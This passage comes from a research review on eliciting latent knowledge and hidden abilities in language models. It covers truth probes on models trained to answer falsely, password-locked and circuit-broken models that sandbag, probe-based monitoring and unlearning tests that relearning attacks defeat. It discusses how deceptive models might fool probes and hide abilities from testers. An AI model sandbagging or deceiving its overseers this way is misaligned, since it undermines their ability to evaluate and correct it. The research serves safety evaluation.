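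The last row is for another method that Burns and colleagues proposed. It takes the difference between the two activation vectors in each contrast pair and finds the direction in which these differences vary most. Like CCS, it needs labels only to decide which end of the direction means "true".

In the middle layers, probes trained on Alice's prompts usually kept tracking the correct answer on Bob's, but in later layers they sometimes switched to the answer the model was about to give. Mallen and colleagues therefore used the earliest layer at which a probe was nearly as accurate as at its best layer, measured on the kind of question it was trained on. This rule doesn't require any of Bob's prompts, so it would also work when nobody knows where the model answers falsely.

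The correct answer was almost as readable on Bob's prompts as on Alice's. A probe trained on Bob's prompts, with correct labels, recovered 98% of the gap. Most of the information the other probes missed was therefore still in the activations, but a probe trained on Alice's easy questions didn't detect it.

Mallen and colleagues also ran the transfer in reverse, training probes to predict Bob's answers on his prompts and applying them to Alice's prompts. These probes didn't follow the model's output either, which suggests that the activations contain Bob's answer even when the model is answering as Alice. Because a differently trained probe could read at least one false answer from the activations, a probe trained on correct labels finds the correct answer because of its labels.

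Prompt wording affected CCS the most. On Mistral 7B, its recovered share fell from 0.67 to −0.01 when Mallen and colleagues put the questions into a mixture of ten or more templates, while the share for ordinary logistic regression rose from 0.63 to 0.70.

Probes may also show that something is wrong without recovering the right answer. Mallen and colleagues recorded the probes' outputs at every layer on Alice's easy questions, then measured how far the outputs on each new question departed from the usual pattern. With the best probes, this measure distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an average AUROC of 0.95. It did worse on the datasets where the model had hardly learned to answer differently as Bob, so it was probably detecting more than his name.

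### Sums and facts

Results for individual datasets suggest that probes recover calculations better than facts. Logistic regression on contrast pairs recovered 0.88 of the gap for multiplication, 0.81 for addition, 0.75 for squaring, 0.73 for modular addition and 0.49 for subtraction. It recovered only 0.40 for SciQ, a set of science questions. The figures were −1.03 for capitals and −2.76 for book authorship.

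The negative figures come mostly from how the score is calculated. Fine-tuning had barely taught the models Bob's errors about capitals, so the floor was 0.89 and the ceiling 0.93. A score of −1.03 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.85, which is a good ranking but 0.04 below a very high floor. For the dataset about authors, the floor and ceiling were both 0.64 to two decimal places. Dividing by such a small difference gave scores between −23.80 and 5.38, depending on the method. Mallen and colleagues averaged the AUROCs over datasets before calculating the overall share, which keeps these two datasets from dominating it.

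SciQ has a milder version of the same problem. When the test included questions of all difficulties, its floor was 0.92, leaving at most 0.08 to recover. Its prompts also include a passage that supports the answer, so the model may be reading the fact from the prompt instead of recalling it from its weights.

The questions about whether a city is in the northern hemisphere are a better test of recall, because the prompt gives only the city's name and the gap between the floor (0.53) and the ceiling (0.87) was wide. Logistic regression on contrast pairs recovered 0.92 of that gap, a larger share than on any of the arithmetic datasets. One dataset isn't conclusive, but these results give no evidence that recalled facts are harder to recover than calculated sums when a model answers falsely.

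### Features that CCS mistakes for knowledge

CCS recovered 0.54 of the gap when Mallen and colleagues trained it on Alice's easy questions and only 0.15 when they trained it on all questions, including Bob's. This drop is unexpected because CCS needs no labels and so ought to benefit from the extra questions.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, offer a likely explanation. They prove that the CCS loss is compatible with any yes-or-no feature of the questions. Let f be such a feature, for instance 1 if the prompt ends with the word "Shed" and 0 if it ends with "Banana". Now take a probe with p⁺ = f and p⁻ = 1 − f. Its losses are

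consistency loss = [f − (1 − (1 − f))]² = 0

confidence loss = min(f, 1 − f)² = 0

so it has the lowest possible loss, and its answer to every question is f.

Farquhar and colleagues also prove that any CCS probe can be turned into a probe for any other feature without changing its loss. On the questions where the probe and the feature disagree, both probabilities are replaced with one minus their value. In the example about cats, 0.8 and 0.3 become 0.2 and 0.7, and the consistency loss is still 0.01. The original confidence loss would fall from 0.09 to 0.04, because it is lower when a probability is close to 0 but not when one is close to 1. Farquhar and colleagues correct this by taking the minimum of p⁺, p⁻, 1 − p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, which makes the confidence loss 0.04 in both cases.

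The proofs show that such probes exist, but a linear function of the activations may be unable to express them, and training may not find them. Farquhar and colleagues therefore ran experiments in which they added "Banana" to half of a set of film reviews and "Shed" to the other half, then trained CCS on the activations of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. CCS's accuracy at telling positive reviews from negative ones fell to chance. Many of the probes instead distinguished the two words perfectly, but others did not, even though the probes differed only in their random starting weights.

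In a more realistic version, each prompt included a randomly chosen opinion from a character called Alice, either "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative". The probes predicted her opinion instead of the review's sentiment. Farquhar and colleagues point out that this doesn't prove the model represents Alice's beliefs. The probes may instead have detected whether the sentiment word in her opinion matched the one at the end of the prompt.

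In their experiment closest to the quirky models, Farquhar and colleagues asked language models for the topic of a text. The prompt described Alice as an anti-capitalist who always gives the wrong answer when the topic is a company. Almost half of the CCS probes gave Alice's wrong answer about companies but did well on other topics. The two simpler unsupervised methods in the comparison mostly gave the right answer. So did the probes on an instruction-tuned model, T5-FLAN-XXL, although Farquhar and colleagues suspect that repeating Alice's view would have changed this.

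Logistic regression trained on correct labels worked well throughout, so the activations contained the information. The problem is therefore how to identify the right feature without labels. Mallen and colleagues' CCS probes may have responded to the difference between Alice and Bob, which would explain why adding Bob's prompts hurt their performance, but the experiment doesn't establish this.

### Attempts to repair CCS

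"Banana" could mislead CCS even though it occurs in both texts of a contrast pair and should therefore cancel out. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (Laurito, Maiya et al., 2024) suggests that this is because models also represent combinations of features, such as whether exactly one of "positive" and "Banana" is present. This combination changes between the two texts, and the direction of the change depends on whether the added word is "Banana".

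To fix this, Laurito and colleagues average the activations within each pair, group the pairs by these averages, and subtract the mean separately within each group. Averaging removes what differs between the two texts, including which one is true, so the groups reflect things like the added word. On Mistral 7B, this raised the accuracy of CCS on reviews with random words from 0.53 to 0.77, compared with 0.94 for logistic regression with labels. They could not reproduce the result of the experiment about companies on three models. Both the original CCS and their version had high accuracy on those models, so the earlier result may be specific to certain models. They say their method still can't distinguish what a model knows from what it represents a character as knowing.

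Schouten and Bloem examined the two parts of the CCS loss separately in Llama-2-7B. Training on the confidence loss alone gave 98% accuracy on sentences about cities and 81% on film reviews. Training on the consistency loss alone gave 70% and 60%. This counts against the original argument for CCS, in which consistency singled out truth and the confidence loss stopped the probe from answering 0.5 to everything.

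They attribute this to how easily a probe can achieve consistency. If the activations hardly vary in some direction, both probabilities will be close to 0.5 and will add up to about one regardless of the statements' content. The confidence loss pushes the probe towards directions with a lot of variation, and in a dataset of contrast pairs, truth is often one of those directions. Schouten and Bloem instead look for directions in which the activations of a pair nearly cancel relative to how much they vary. They find these directions with an exact calculation, so the result no longer depends on a random start.

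The new version removes the element of chance from CCS but is only about as accurate, so it still struggles on the hard datasets. On RTE, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, CCS averaged only 54%. Schouten and Bloem attribute such failures to datasets whose pairs differ in more than one feature. In Farquhar and colleagues' prompts, Alice's opinion could still be the feature that contrasts most strongly.

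Other consistency conditions might exclude random words. Farquhar and colleagues doubt they would exclude other people's beliefs, because a model that predicts text well will often need to represent what a religious group or a political party believes, and those beliefs can be as consistent as its own. When Mallen and colleagues trained CCS only on questions they trusted, it was less accurate than probes trained with labels, but it rarely switched to the model's false output on Bob's prompts. They would like a method that switches as rarely as CCS did and is as accurate as the probes trained with labels.

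### Using a probe on a later version of the model

These experiments used models from 2024 or earlier. Research on probes has since moved towards monitoring. For example, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues studied probes for deceptive responses in 2025, and researchers also tried such probes in an audit game about sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). A probe used for monitoring has to keep working after developers update the model.

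Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, tested this with probes for harmful requests. The training prompts included pairs with similar wording, such as "How can I kill a person?" and "How can I kill a Python process?" He trained a probe on each of four base models with about 7 to 32 billion parameters, then applied it unchanged to the developer's chat version of the same model and to a distilled version, which DeepSeek had made by fine-tuning the base model on text from its reasoning model R1.

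In the later versions, the direction from the average harmless prompt to the average harmful one had turned by 17° to 35°. Yet the probes' AUROCs, which were between 0.878 and 0.931 on the base models, changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. On a second set of prompts that Tsatsos hadn't used for training, they changed by −0.015 to +0.053.

Under simple assumptions about the shape of the data, a probe would keep cos 30°, or 87%, of the original separation between the two classes after a turn of 30°. On the distilled models, the probes kept more than this calculation predicts for their angles, between 88% and 98% of the separation that a newly trained probe achieved. A linear probe responds only to movement along its own weight vector w, so part of the turn may have been in directions that don't affect it.

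The probes did less well at detecting harm. On the second set, the base models' probes had AUROCs between 0.669 and 0.840, compared with 0.640 for a text-only classifier. They flagged 29% to 42% of the prompts that only sounded dangerous. A cut-off that caught 90% of the harmful prompts in the first set caught only 19% to 34% in the second.

Harmfulness and truth are different properties, so a truth direction may not hold up under fine-tuning as well as a harmfulness direction. However, Tsatsos cites a finding by Shrivastava and Holtzman (2025) that probes trained on base models often work on the chat versions. If truth probes also keep working after fine-tuning, researchers could train one before the fine-tuning that might teach a model to answer falsely, and they wouldn't need to find prompts on which they trust the fine-tuned model.

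### How much the planted errors changed

The models may have kept the correct answer alongside Bob's errors only because the training was light. Mallen and colleagues used LoRA with an inner dimension of 8 to change the models as little as possible. When they fine-tuned all the weights instead, the share recovered by the best probes on Bob's hard questions fell from 0.76 to 0.69, and the average over all methods from 0.56 to 0.53. So the result doesn't depend on LoRA, but full fine-tuning on the same questions is still much less training than a model gets when it first learns from text.

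Half of the fine-tuning task was to answer correctly as Alice, so each model also had to keep the correct computation rather than replace it with Bob's. In the arithmetic prompts, the name comes after the sum, as in "23 + 45 = 68. Bob:". The models process text from left to right, so their activations on the sum can't depend on who is answering. The probes also did well on the questions about hemispheres, where the name comes first, so word order can't be the whole explanation.

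*An experiment on hidden cognition* describes a small experiment with Llama-3-8B-Instruct that shows what may happen when training removes a behaviour completely. The model first learned to use the word "surprise" whenever a user's details met a complicated condition involving gender, employment, education and other attributes. A linear probe could tell whether a user met the condition with 74% accuracy before this training, partly because single details such as gender are informative, and with 100% accuracy afterwards. The model then learned to answer normally for everyone. About 200 examples were enough to eliminate the behaviour, but newly trained probes were still about 90% accurate, and about 85% accurate after 10,000 examples.

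The information lasted much longer than the behaviour, but it did fade. The design is weak, according to the post, and an accuracy of 85% is hard to interpret because the model already represents many of the details for other purposes. The experiment also used LoRA, and nothing in the second round of training penalised the model for continuing to compute the condition. The experiment can't show whether longer training would bring probe accuracy back down to 74%.

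Mallen and colleagues mention two further reasons for caution. Their models had only two characters to represent, whereas a model trained on ordinary text could hardly keep every person's opinion on every question in its activations. Their models also computed the truth to answer the questions used to train the probes, but a deceptive model might instead compute what its overseers want to hear. A probe trained on questions the overseers can check could then fail in the same way as the human simulator.

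The researchers also supplied every question that the probes answered, so these results concern only knowledge that a prompt had already called up.

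## Fine-tuning tests on abilities that were hidden or unlearned

A model may also have an ability that it doesn't use on any prompt researchers have tried. A probe may then find nothing, because the model never does the relevant computation. In fine-tuning-based elicitation, researchers change the weights a little and check whether the ability appears.

In supervised fine-tuning, researchers collect problems with good answers, known as demonstrations, and train the model to reproduce the answers. The loss for one demonstration is

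L = −[log P(y₁ | x) + log P(y₂ | x, y₁) + …]

where x is the problem and y₁, y₂ and so on are the tokens of the answer. Reinforcement learning doesn't need demonstrations. The model writes its own answers, a grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Either way, the researchers then test the model on new problems and can calculate the recovered share of the gap, as Mallen and colleagues did for probes, with the score before fine-tuning as the floor. If a model solves 10% of the problems before fine-tuning and 50% afterwards, and the ceiling is 60%, fine-tuning has recovered 80% of the gap. With an ordinary model, though, nobody knows the ceiling, so a low score after fine-tuning is hard to interpret.

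### Password-locked models

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, avoided this problem by building models with a known ceiling. They trained each model to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't, so the score with the password is the ceiling. They then tried to bring out the ability without the password.

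They say a model has an ability if some reasonable prompt would make it perform well. For example, a reasonable prompt could ask the model to act as a professional translator from French, but it couldn't include a French-English dictionary, because that would supply the ability itself.

| Task | Problems | Locked model | Weak model it imitates | Result with good demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
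| Writing code | 3,837 | Deepseek-7B-Coder | Pythia-1B | One is often enough for most of the gap |
| Maths with written reasoning | 12,500 | Deepseek-7B-Math | Pythia-1B | One is often enough for most of the gap |
| Explaining the mistake in a piece of code | 3,726 | Deepseek-7B-Coder | Pythia-1B | Quick gains that stop short of the ceiling |
| MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects | 15,439 | Mistral-7B | Pythia-7B | Most of the gap takes a few hundred |

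Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that MMLU needs more demonstrations than programming tasks because its answers are shorter. A program contains more information than a single letter and is harder to memorise. It also shows more clearly which kind of answer the researchers want, because a weak model picks the right letter a quarter of the time by luck but hardly ever writes working code.

Fine-tuning on the reference code critiques never reached the ceiling, because these demonstrations didn't suit the model. The strong version of the model had learned to write critiques partly through reinforcement learning, and it wrote better ones than a model could learn to write from the references. Fine-tuning on the strong version's own critiques came very close to the ceiling, but someone testing a real model for a hidden ability wouldn't have those critiques.

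Poor demonstrations were a bigger problem. When the answers came from Llama 7B, which often gets these problems wrong, the locked models ended up better than Llama 7B but often far below their full ability, and more demonstrations didn't close the gap. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that Anthropic had tested Claude 3 for dangerous abilities by fine-tuning it on demonstrations from an earlier Claude, so those tests may have underestimated it. As a check, they also fine-tuned the locked models on the weak model's answers. This slightly raised the scores on two of the four tasks, so a small improvement after fine-tuning needn't come from anything good in the examples.

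### Unlocking one ability with examples of another

The tester may have demonstrations for only some of the abilities a model is hiding. Greenblatt and colleagues fine-tuned locked models on 512 demonstrations from a single domain and tested them on others. Training on one area or difficulty level of maths unlocked the rest. The effect usually carried over between groups of MMLU subjects too, although less evenly, and between code and maths when the same model had both locked. It also carried over when each domain had its own password, but those locks were weaker to begin with. Demonstrations from a domain where the model had not been locked were much less effective.

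These results suggest that the models had learned something like a single switch between good and bad answers, which examples from any locked subject could flip. Greenblatt and colleagues similarly suggest that correctness in general is more salient to the model than correctness in biology. If so, the tester doesn't need an example of every hidden ability. A model that hides each ability in a different way would be harder to unlock.

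### Grading without demonstrations

When nobody can write good answers but somebody can recognise them, reinforcement learning may work instead. One method Greenblatt and colleagues tried was expert iteration, in which the model writes 640 answers, a grader picks the best 64, and the model trains on those. They repeated this 50 times, and it recovered most of the hidden performance on code and code critiques.

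Reinforcement learning did much worse on maths when the locked model was imitating Pythia-1B, which solves so few of the problems that the grader rarely had a correct answer to reward. In the most extreme case, the model was locked to output random tokens without the password, and reinforcement learning made no progress. Fine-tuning on a few mediocre demonstrations before reinforcement learning often reached high scores in fewer steps than reinforcement learning alone.

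Greenblatt and colleagues' locked models were probably easier to explore than a model that hides an ability strategically. The weak model had been trained on the strong model's answers, so its attempts at least had the right form. Greenblatt and colleagues warn that a real model might never produce an answer close enough to a good one for the grader to reward.

### Harder locks

A password lock added by fine-tuning may leave the original ability largely intact. To check whether this made their results too optimistic, Greenblatt and colleagues trained small transformers with 18 million parameters on a toy task of applying a series of functions to four digits. Half of the 32 functions did nothing without the password. The researchers locked some models by fine-tuning and trained others from scratch on data that already included the lock. The models locked from scratch took two to four times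 as many demonstrations to unlock, but still only a small number.

For *The Elicitation Game* (2025), Hofstätter and colleagues built more resistant models by adding circuit breaking to password-locked models. Circuit breaking is training that pushes the activations on chosen prompts away from their original directions. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026), which uses the same two types of model, explains that circuit breaking changes the internal representations as well as the output when the password is absent. On multiple-choice questions, prompting could bring out the hidden ability in both types of model. On code generation, prompting and activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to the activations, failed on the circuit-broken models, and only fine-tuning worked. The ability was therefore still in the weights,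 even though circuit breaking disrupts what a probe would read.

A tester who compares activations needs an example of the model answering honestly, but using the password to get one would defeat the purpose of the test. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* instead starts the model's answer for it, which partly restores the hidden ability without any training. Comparing activations with and without the started answer then identifies attention heads that may be involved in hiding the ability.

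Even the harder models may be too easy a test of fine-tuning. Fine-tuning also brought out hidden abilities in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), but the paper notes as a limitation that models that underperform because of their own goals, or because of reasoning during the task, may be harder to unlock than models with passwords.

### How small an update can be

If a single demonstration can unlock an ability, a very small change to the weights may also be enough. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (NeurIPS 2025) describes experiments that trained only a few randomly chosen parameters. Training 10 to 100 parameters recovered up to 50% of the performance gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned version, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. The share recovered followed a logistic curve in the number of trained parameters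 across several task formats, model families and model sizes.

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, went further with reinforcement learning. Ordinary LoRA needs millions of trainable numbers even at an inner dimension of 1. Their version, TinyLoRA, changes a matrix W to

W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + … + vᵤPᵤ)Vᵀ

U, Σ and V come from a singular value decomposition of W and describe the directions in which W acts most strongly. The matrices P₁ to Pᵤ are random and fixed. Training sets only the numbers v₁ to vᵤ, which many layers can share. The update can therefore do little more than recombine directions that W already uses.

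Reinforcement learning with 13 trainable parameters raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, from 76% to 91%. With 120 parameters, the score reached 95%. Supervised fine-tuning with the same numbers of parameters reached only 83% and 84%. Morris and colleagues think this is because supervised fine-tuning has to fit every token of the worked solutions, including wording irrelevant to getting the answer right, while reinforcement learning supplies only a score. Their reinforcement learning made three passes through 7,500 problems, with four attempts at each problem per pass, so the model received 90,000 right-or-wrong scores, or at most 90,000 bits of information.

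Part of the 15-point gain may have come from the test format. For their comparison on harder maths, Morris and colleagues take the baseline from another team's evaluation, in which the same model scores 88.2% on GSM8K before fine-tuning. In that comparison, training 13 parameters raised the average over six maths benchmarks from 40.3% to 50.1%, about 66% of the gain from full fine-tuning, which reached 55.2%. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that Qwen may also have seen similar problems in pretraining, which would weaken the result as evidence of new learning but not as evidence that fine-tuning can elicit existing abilities.

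### Eliciting or teaching

The number of trained parameters limits how much the training can have taught. Thirteen 16-bit numbers hold 208 bits, enough to store the answers to 104 four-choice questions but not how to read English, set up an equation and multiply. Those abilities must have been in the original weights. The same kind of counting rules out learning 180 unrelated answers from 20 examples.

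But 208 bits can hold a short, useful instruction, such as "write out the steps before answering." The experiment doesn't show whether the model already tended to do this on some prompts. Recovering half the gap with 100 parameters is also less informative if the pretrained model lost much of its score by answering in the wrong format.

The number of parameters isn't the only way to measure how little the training added. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, put examples, weight changes and prompts on a common scale. They define the complexity of a task T at a score δ as the length of the shortest program that reaches the score, and the information in a model's weights θ as

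I(T_δ; θ) = C(T_δ) − C(T_δ | θ)

C(T_δ | θ) is the length of the shortest such program that can use the model. The program includes any training examples, trained parameters or prompts it needs. Nobody can calculate the exact minimum, but any program that works gives an upper limit. The tasks covered maths, translation and following instructions. For models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, programs of up to 151 kilobytes were enough for strong performance on some of these tasks.

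Vergara-Browne and colleagues also compared models at different stages of training. Pretraining made strong performance possible, but getting the best score from a pretrained model typically took a program of megabytes to gigabytes. After the developers' further training, far shorter programs reached the same level. So an ability can depend on what the weights already hold and still need a lot of further information to use. The researchers don't name a program length at which eliciting turns into teaching, because they see no principled way to choose one.

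Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, measure how much a model takes from its training examples. They add up the loss on each of n examples just before the model trains on it, then subtract what n new examples would cost the final model:

EDL = ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ − n · (average loss on new examples)

Two models could each train on 1,000 four-choice questions and end with the same loss of 0.1 bits per question, but have very different EDLs. If the first model has a loss of 2 bits on the first ten questions and 0.1 on all the others, its EDL is 119 − 100 = 19 bits. If the second model's loss falls steadily from 2 to 0.1, its EDL is about 1,050 − 100 = 950 bits, which means the training examples contributed far more to it.

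A small EDL doesn't prove that the model had the ability before fine-tuning. Donoway and colleagues show that one example can be enough to settle which of many possible rules applies. A good answer to "What is 2 + 2?" might be "4", "a simple addition problem" or "2 × 2", and a single demonstration shows which one the researcher wants. In this case the model already knows how to give all three answers, but the EDL could also be small for a model that learned a new cipher from a single message, so researchers still need a comparison model without the ability.

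### Testing whether unlearning removed a fact

Unlearning is further training that aims to remove particular knowledge from a model. If the model then fails questions about that knowledge, the weights may no longer contain it, or they may contain it and stop the model from using it. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define removal by imagining that the fact had been different. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If it had been founded in 1949, the original model would have learned that date instead. Unlearning has removed the fact only if the resulting weights would be no different, apart from chance variation in training. If Y is the correct answer and U(θ) the weights after unlearning, this means

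I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where I is mutual information. Nobody can calculate this directly for a large model, so they designed a test that uses fine-tuning. The researcher collects facts that reveal nothing about one another, such as the years of unrelated events, and applies unlearning to all of them. The next step is to fine-tune the model on some of the facts, which form a set T, and ask about the others, which form a set V. Learning when one event happened shouldn't reveal when another did. If the model gets the questions in V right, it must still have had those answers in its weights.

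Deeb and Roger used 628 facts for fine-tuning and 157 for testing in each run, mostly with Llama 3 8B. They tried three methods of unlearning. Gradient difference trains the model to make the unwanted text less likely while keeping other text likely. RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) disturbs the activations on unwanted topics and tries to preserve them elsewhere. The third method trains the model on wrong answers. They applied the unlearning to ordinary prose and used multiple-choice questions for the fine-tuning and the test. Their measure is

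recovery rate = accuracy on V of the unlearned model after fine-tuning / accuracy on V of the original model after the same fine-tuning

For facts from pretraining, the rate was at least 88% with every method, as long as unlearning had reduced the model's accuracy on other topics by no more than 5%. For the dates of events, accuracy on V was still high after fine-tuning even when RMU was strong enough to reduce accuracy on other topics to 25%.

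The 88% recovery rate somewhat overstates how much fine-tuning recovered, because it doesn't correct for guessing. If the original model scores 70% on four-choice questions, a recovery rate of 88% means the fine-tuned model scores about 62%. Guessing gives 25%, so fine-tuning has still recovered about 81% of the original performance above chance.

Deeb and Roger, citing earlier work, note that linear probes have low accuracy on models after RMU. Jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) can still extract the knowledge from these models. RMU acts on the activations, so it removes much of what a probe could read but leaves the weights able to produce the answer. A probe's failure to find an unlearned fact is therefore poor evidence that the model has lost it.

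### Facts that a model learned recently

The results were different for facts learned through fine-tuning. Deeb and Roger invented people with random birth years, fine-tuned the model on them and then applied unlearning. The recovery rate was high after RMU, but below 35% after either gradient difference or training on wrong answers. A model that had never seen the birth years reached at most 31.2% in the same test, so there was probably little left to recover. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes shallow changes that are easy to reverse. If so, experiments that teach a model invented facts and then remove them will make unlearning look more effective than it is on knowledge from pretraining.

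They also used the birthdays to set up a case where they could be sure the facts were hidden rather than removed. They first trained only the earlier half of the layers, until the model got 98% of the birthdays right. Then they froze those layers and applied unlearning to the later half, while training the model to keep other birthdays from the same set. Accuracy fell to 35% on the unwanted birthdays and was 82% on the others. Fine-tuning on some of the unwanted birthdays raised accuracy on the rest of them to 83%. The test could therefore recover facts even when the model had learned to hide some people's birthdays while still giving other people's.

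Deeb and Roger expect the test to miss hidden facts if a model suppresses each one in a different part of the network, because reversing the suppression of one would not recover the others. The test also doesn't work for skills, since nobody can divide a skill such as writing code into independent pieces.

### When the test supplies the answers

Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, argue that many such tests teach the model what they are meant to recover. They fine-tuned Phi-1.5 on multiple-choice questions about fictional authors from the TOFU benchmark. Phi-1.5 was released before TOFU, so it couldn't have known about these authors. Training on 100 to 500 of the questions still substantially raised its accuracy on the others. The questions must contain regularities that help a model guess, or share information in some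 other way. There are ten questions about each author, so some of the gain could have come from authors who appeared in both the training and test questions, unless the split kept them apart.

A prompt can supply answers too. Earlier researchers used an optimised string of 100 tokens to raise an unlearned model's accuracy to about 55% on questions about hazardous biology. Feng and colleagues estimate that encoding that many answers would take about 1,430 bits, and that the string could hold about 1,500. They then optimised such a string on a model that had memorised the test answers and gave it to a different model, whose accuracy rose from 39.9% to 53.8%. The bit count means that a high score isn't enough to show that the unlearned model contained the answers, though it doesn't prove that the earlier string contained them.

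This criticism applies less to the invented birthdays, because Deeb and Roger could compare their results with those of a model that had never seen the facts. They had no such model for the facts from pretraining. They removed related questions from those datasets as far as they could, but without a comparison they couldn't rule out that shared patterns had helped the model somewhat.

### Relearning tests in 2026

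Several later experiments include this comparison. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) examines fine-tuning on harmless text that doesn't contain the forgotten material. The unlearned model tends to recover that material, while a model retrained without it ideally should not. The paper attributes the recovery to syntax. If so, the topic of the new text only partly predicts what the model may recover.

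*Spectral Unlearning* (2026) describes a test in which a model is made to unlearn 10% of a dataset and is then fine-tuned on a tenth of that 10%. It is compared with a model trained only on the other 90%. With one version of the paper's method, the two models stay close throughout the fine-tuning, as measured by how easily a short beginning of an answer brings out the rest. This is better evidence of removal than a low score before fine-tuning, though a longer or different attack might still reveal a difference between the two models.

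*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) uses Deeb and Roger's test to evaluate an addition to existing unlearning methods. The addition targets minor components of a model's representations. A method can look robust just because it left more of the knowledge accessible at first, leaving less to recover. The experiment therefore compares models that had nearly the same accuracy on the unwanted facts before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, models unlearned with the addition were consistently less accurate on the held-out facts than those unlearned without it.

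Other new methods have done less well. *BLADE* (2026) introduces a method that scored much higher than its rivals on a standard TOFU comparison, but both it and a competing method did worse after the model was trained on the forgotten material again. Because that attack uses all of the forgotten material, it can't show whether the facts were hidden or learned afresh. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026), the methods that looked best before relearning let the most forgotten knowledge return after it.

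In the same evaluation, gradient ascent, which trains a model to make the unwanted text less likely, had badly damaged Zephyr-7B's general abilities. Fine-tuning then raised its accuracy on questions about the unwanted material by about 17 points, but its general accuracy also rose, from 26% to 55%. Much of the 17-point gain probably came from the model being able to answer questions again. The damage fits the finding in *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) that current methods tend either to leave the knowledge recoverable or to destroy too much else.

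Fine-tuning sometimes restores knowledge beyond the topic of the examples. In *Beyond Forgetting* (2026), fine-tuning on a few samples related to the removed material fully restored the knowledge, and fine-tuning on biology also restored knowledge of cybersecurity. Unrelated samples had no such effect. Biology texts can't have taught the model cybersecurity, so they must have undone some suppression that affected both subjects.

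### Models that never learned the material

The most direct comparison is with a model that never read the relevant text. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. They trained one on all of the data and others on data filtered to remove biology documents that could help someone cause harm. The stricter version of the filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a list, which was about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9% in a shorter final stage. A milder version did the same, except that in the final stage it used a trained classifier to restore documents that were probably harmless.

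The study measured this knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions used as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. It doesn't test whether a model can help someone do harm. Always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of the original questions right, so the study added two stricter tests. One left out questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. The other scored each possible answer separately, so the model couldn't compare them. The filtered models performed at chance on the second test and about as well as the unfiltered model on general knowledge.

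O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on about 300 million tokens of scientific text on the unwanted topics. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 training steps, more than ten times as much training as the comparison safeguards, which applied circuit breaking to the unfiltered model. They also note that earlier methods for protecting models consistently fail within several hundred steps. Bringing back suppressed knowledge is much quicker than teaching it, even when the training text contains the material.

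Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles is more revealing, since they don't teach the unwanted biology. It quickly undid the circuit breaking, but the filtered models' scores on the dangerous topics didn't change. The knowledge that returned after circuit breaking must therefore have been in the weights all along. *Beyond Forgetting* found that unrelated samples don't restore knowledge, but it used only a few samples and other methods of suppression. Whether unrelated text restores knowledge may therefore depend on both the amount of training and how the knowledge was suppressed.

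The comparison supports Deeb and Roger's main conclusion but doesn't reproduce their experiment, because O'Brien and colleagues trained on text about the unwanted topics and did not split independent facts into two sets. Running the split test on a filtered model would be useful, since any improvement on the held-out questions would show how much the format and shared patterns contribute.

Filtering keeps knowledge out of a model's weights but doesn't stop the model from using knowledge supplied in the prompt. The filtered models could answer questions about the missing biology when the prompt included a passage with the answer. Circuit breaking blocked this, and combining it with filtering also gave better protection against some other attacks. None of the models withstood fine-tuning combined with a passage that contained the answer.

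### What the tester has to supply

Testers have to think of an ability before they can use these methods to look for it. Greenblatt and colleagues tested for code and maths because they had hidden those abilities themselves. The unlearning experiments start with a list of facts that should be gone. Unlocking one subject can also unlock others, which makes the search easier. A tester who tries to elicit biology may also bring out chemistry, but will only notice by asking a chemistry question.

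The tester also needs good demonstrations or a reliable way to grade answers. When a model is better than the people testing it, they can't demonstrate its best work and may not recognise it. Results from code and school maths, where a program can check the answer, may not carry over to tasks such as judging whether a research plan will work.

A successful test shows that the weights support an ability, but not whether the model used it in a particular run. Suppose a model summarises a contract without mentioning a mistake in it. Fine-tuning on other contracts might show that the model can find such mistakes, and the fine-tuned model might then point out this one. But it would have different weights and would be processing the contract again with a new instruction to look for mistakes. The original model may not have detected the mistake while writing its summary, or it may have detected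 it and left it out. To find out which, a researcher would have to read the activations from the original run.

Researchers could also fine-tune a model to report its conclusions about each case, but this might produce a human simulator, as in the vault problem. Experiments on password-locked models don't test for this failure, because the researchers have the correct answer to every problem.

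## Facts from ordinary training: stored, recalled and readable

When researchers plant an error in a model or lock one of its abilities, they know what the model ought to know. But most of a model's knowledge comes from ordinary text, and nobody has trained the model to hide it. To measure this knowledge, researchers first have to decide what counts as knowing a fact.

To test whether a model has learned a fact, researchers can ask the model for it, or train a probe and check whether the probe ranks the right answer above the wrong ones. They can also fine-tune the model on similar facts and then ask about this one, or teach it something new that depends on the fact and check whether it draws the right conclusion.

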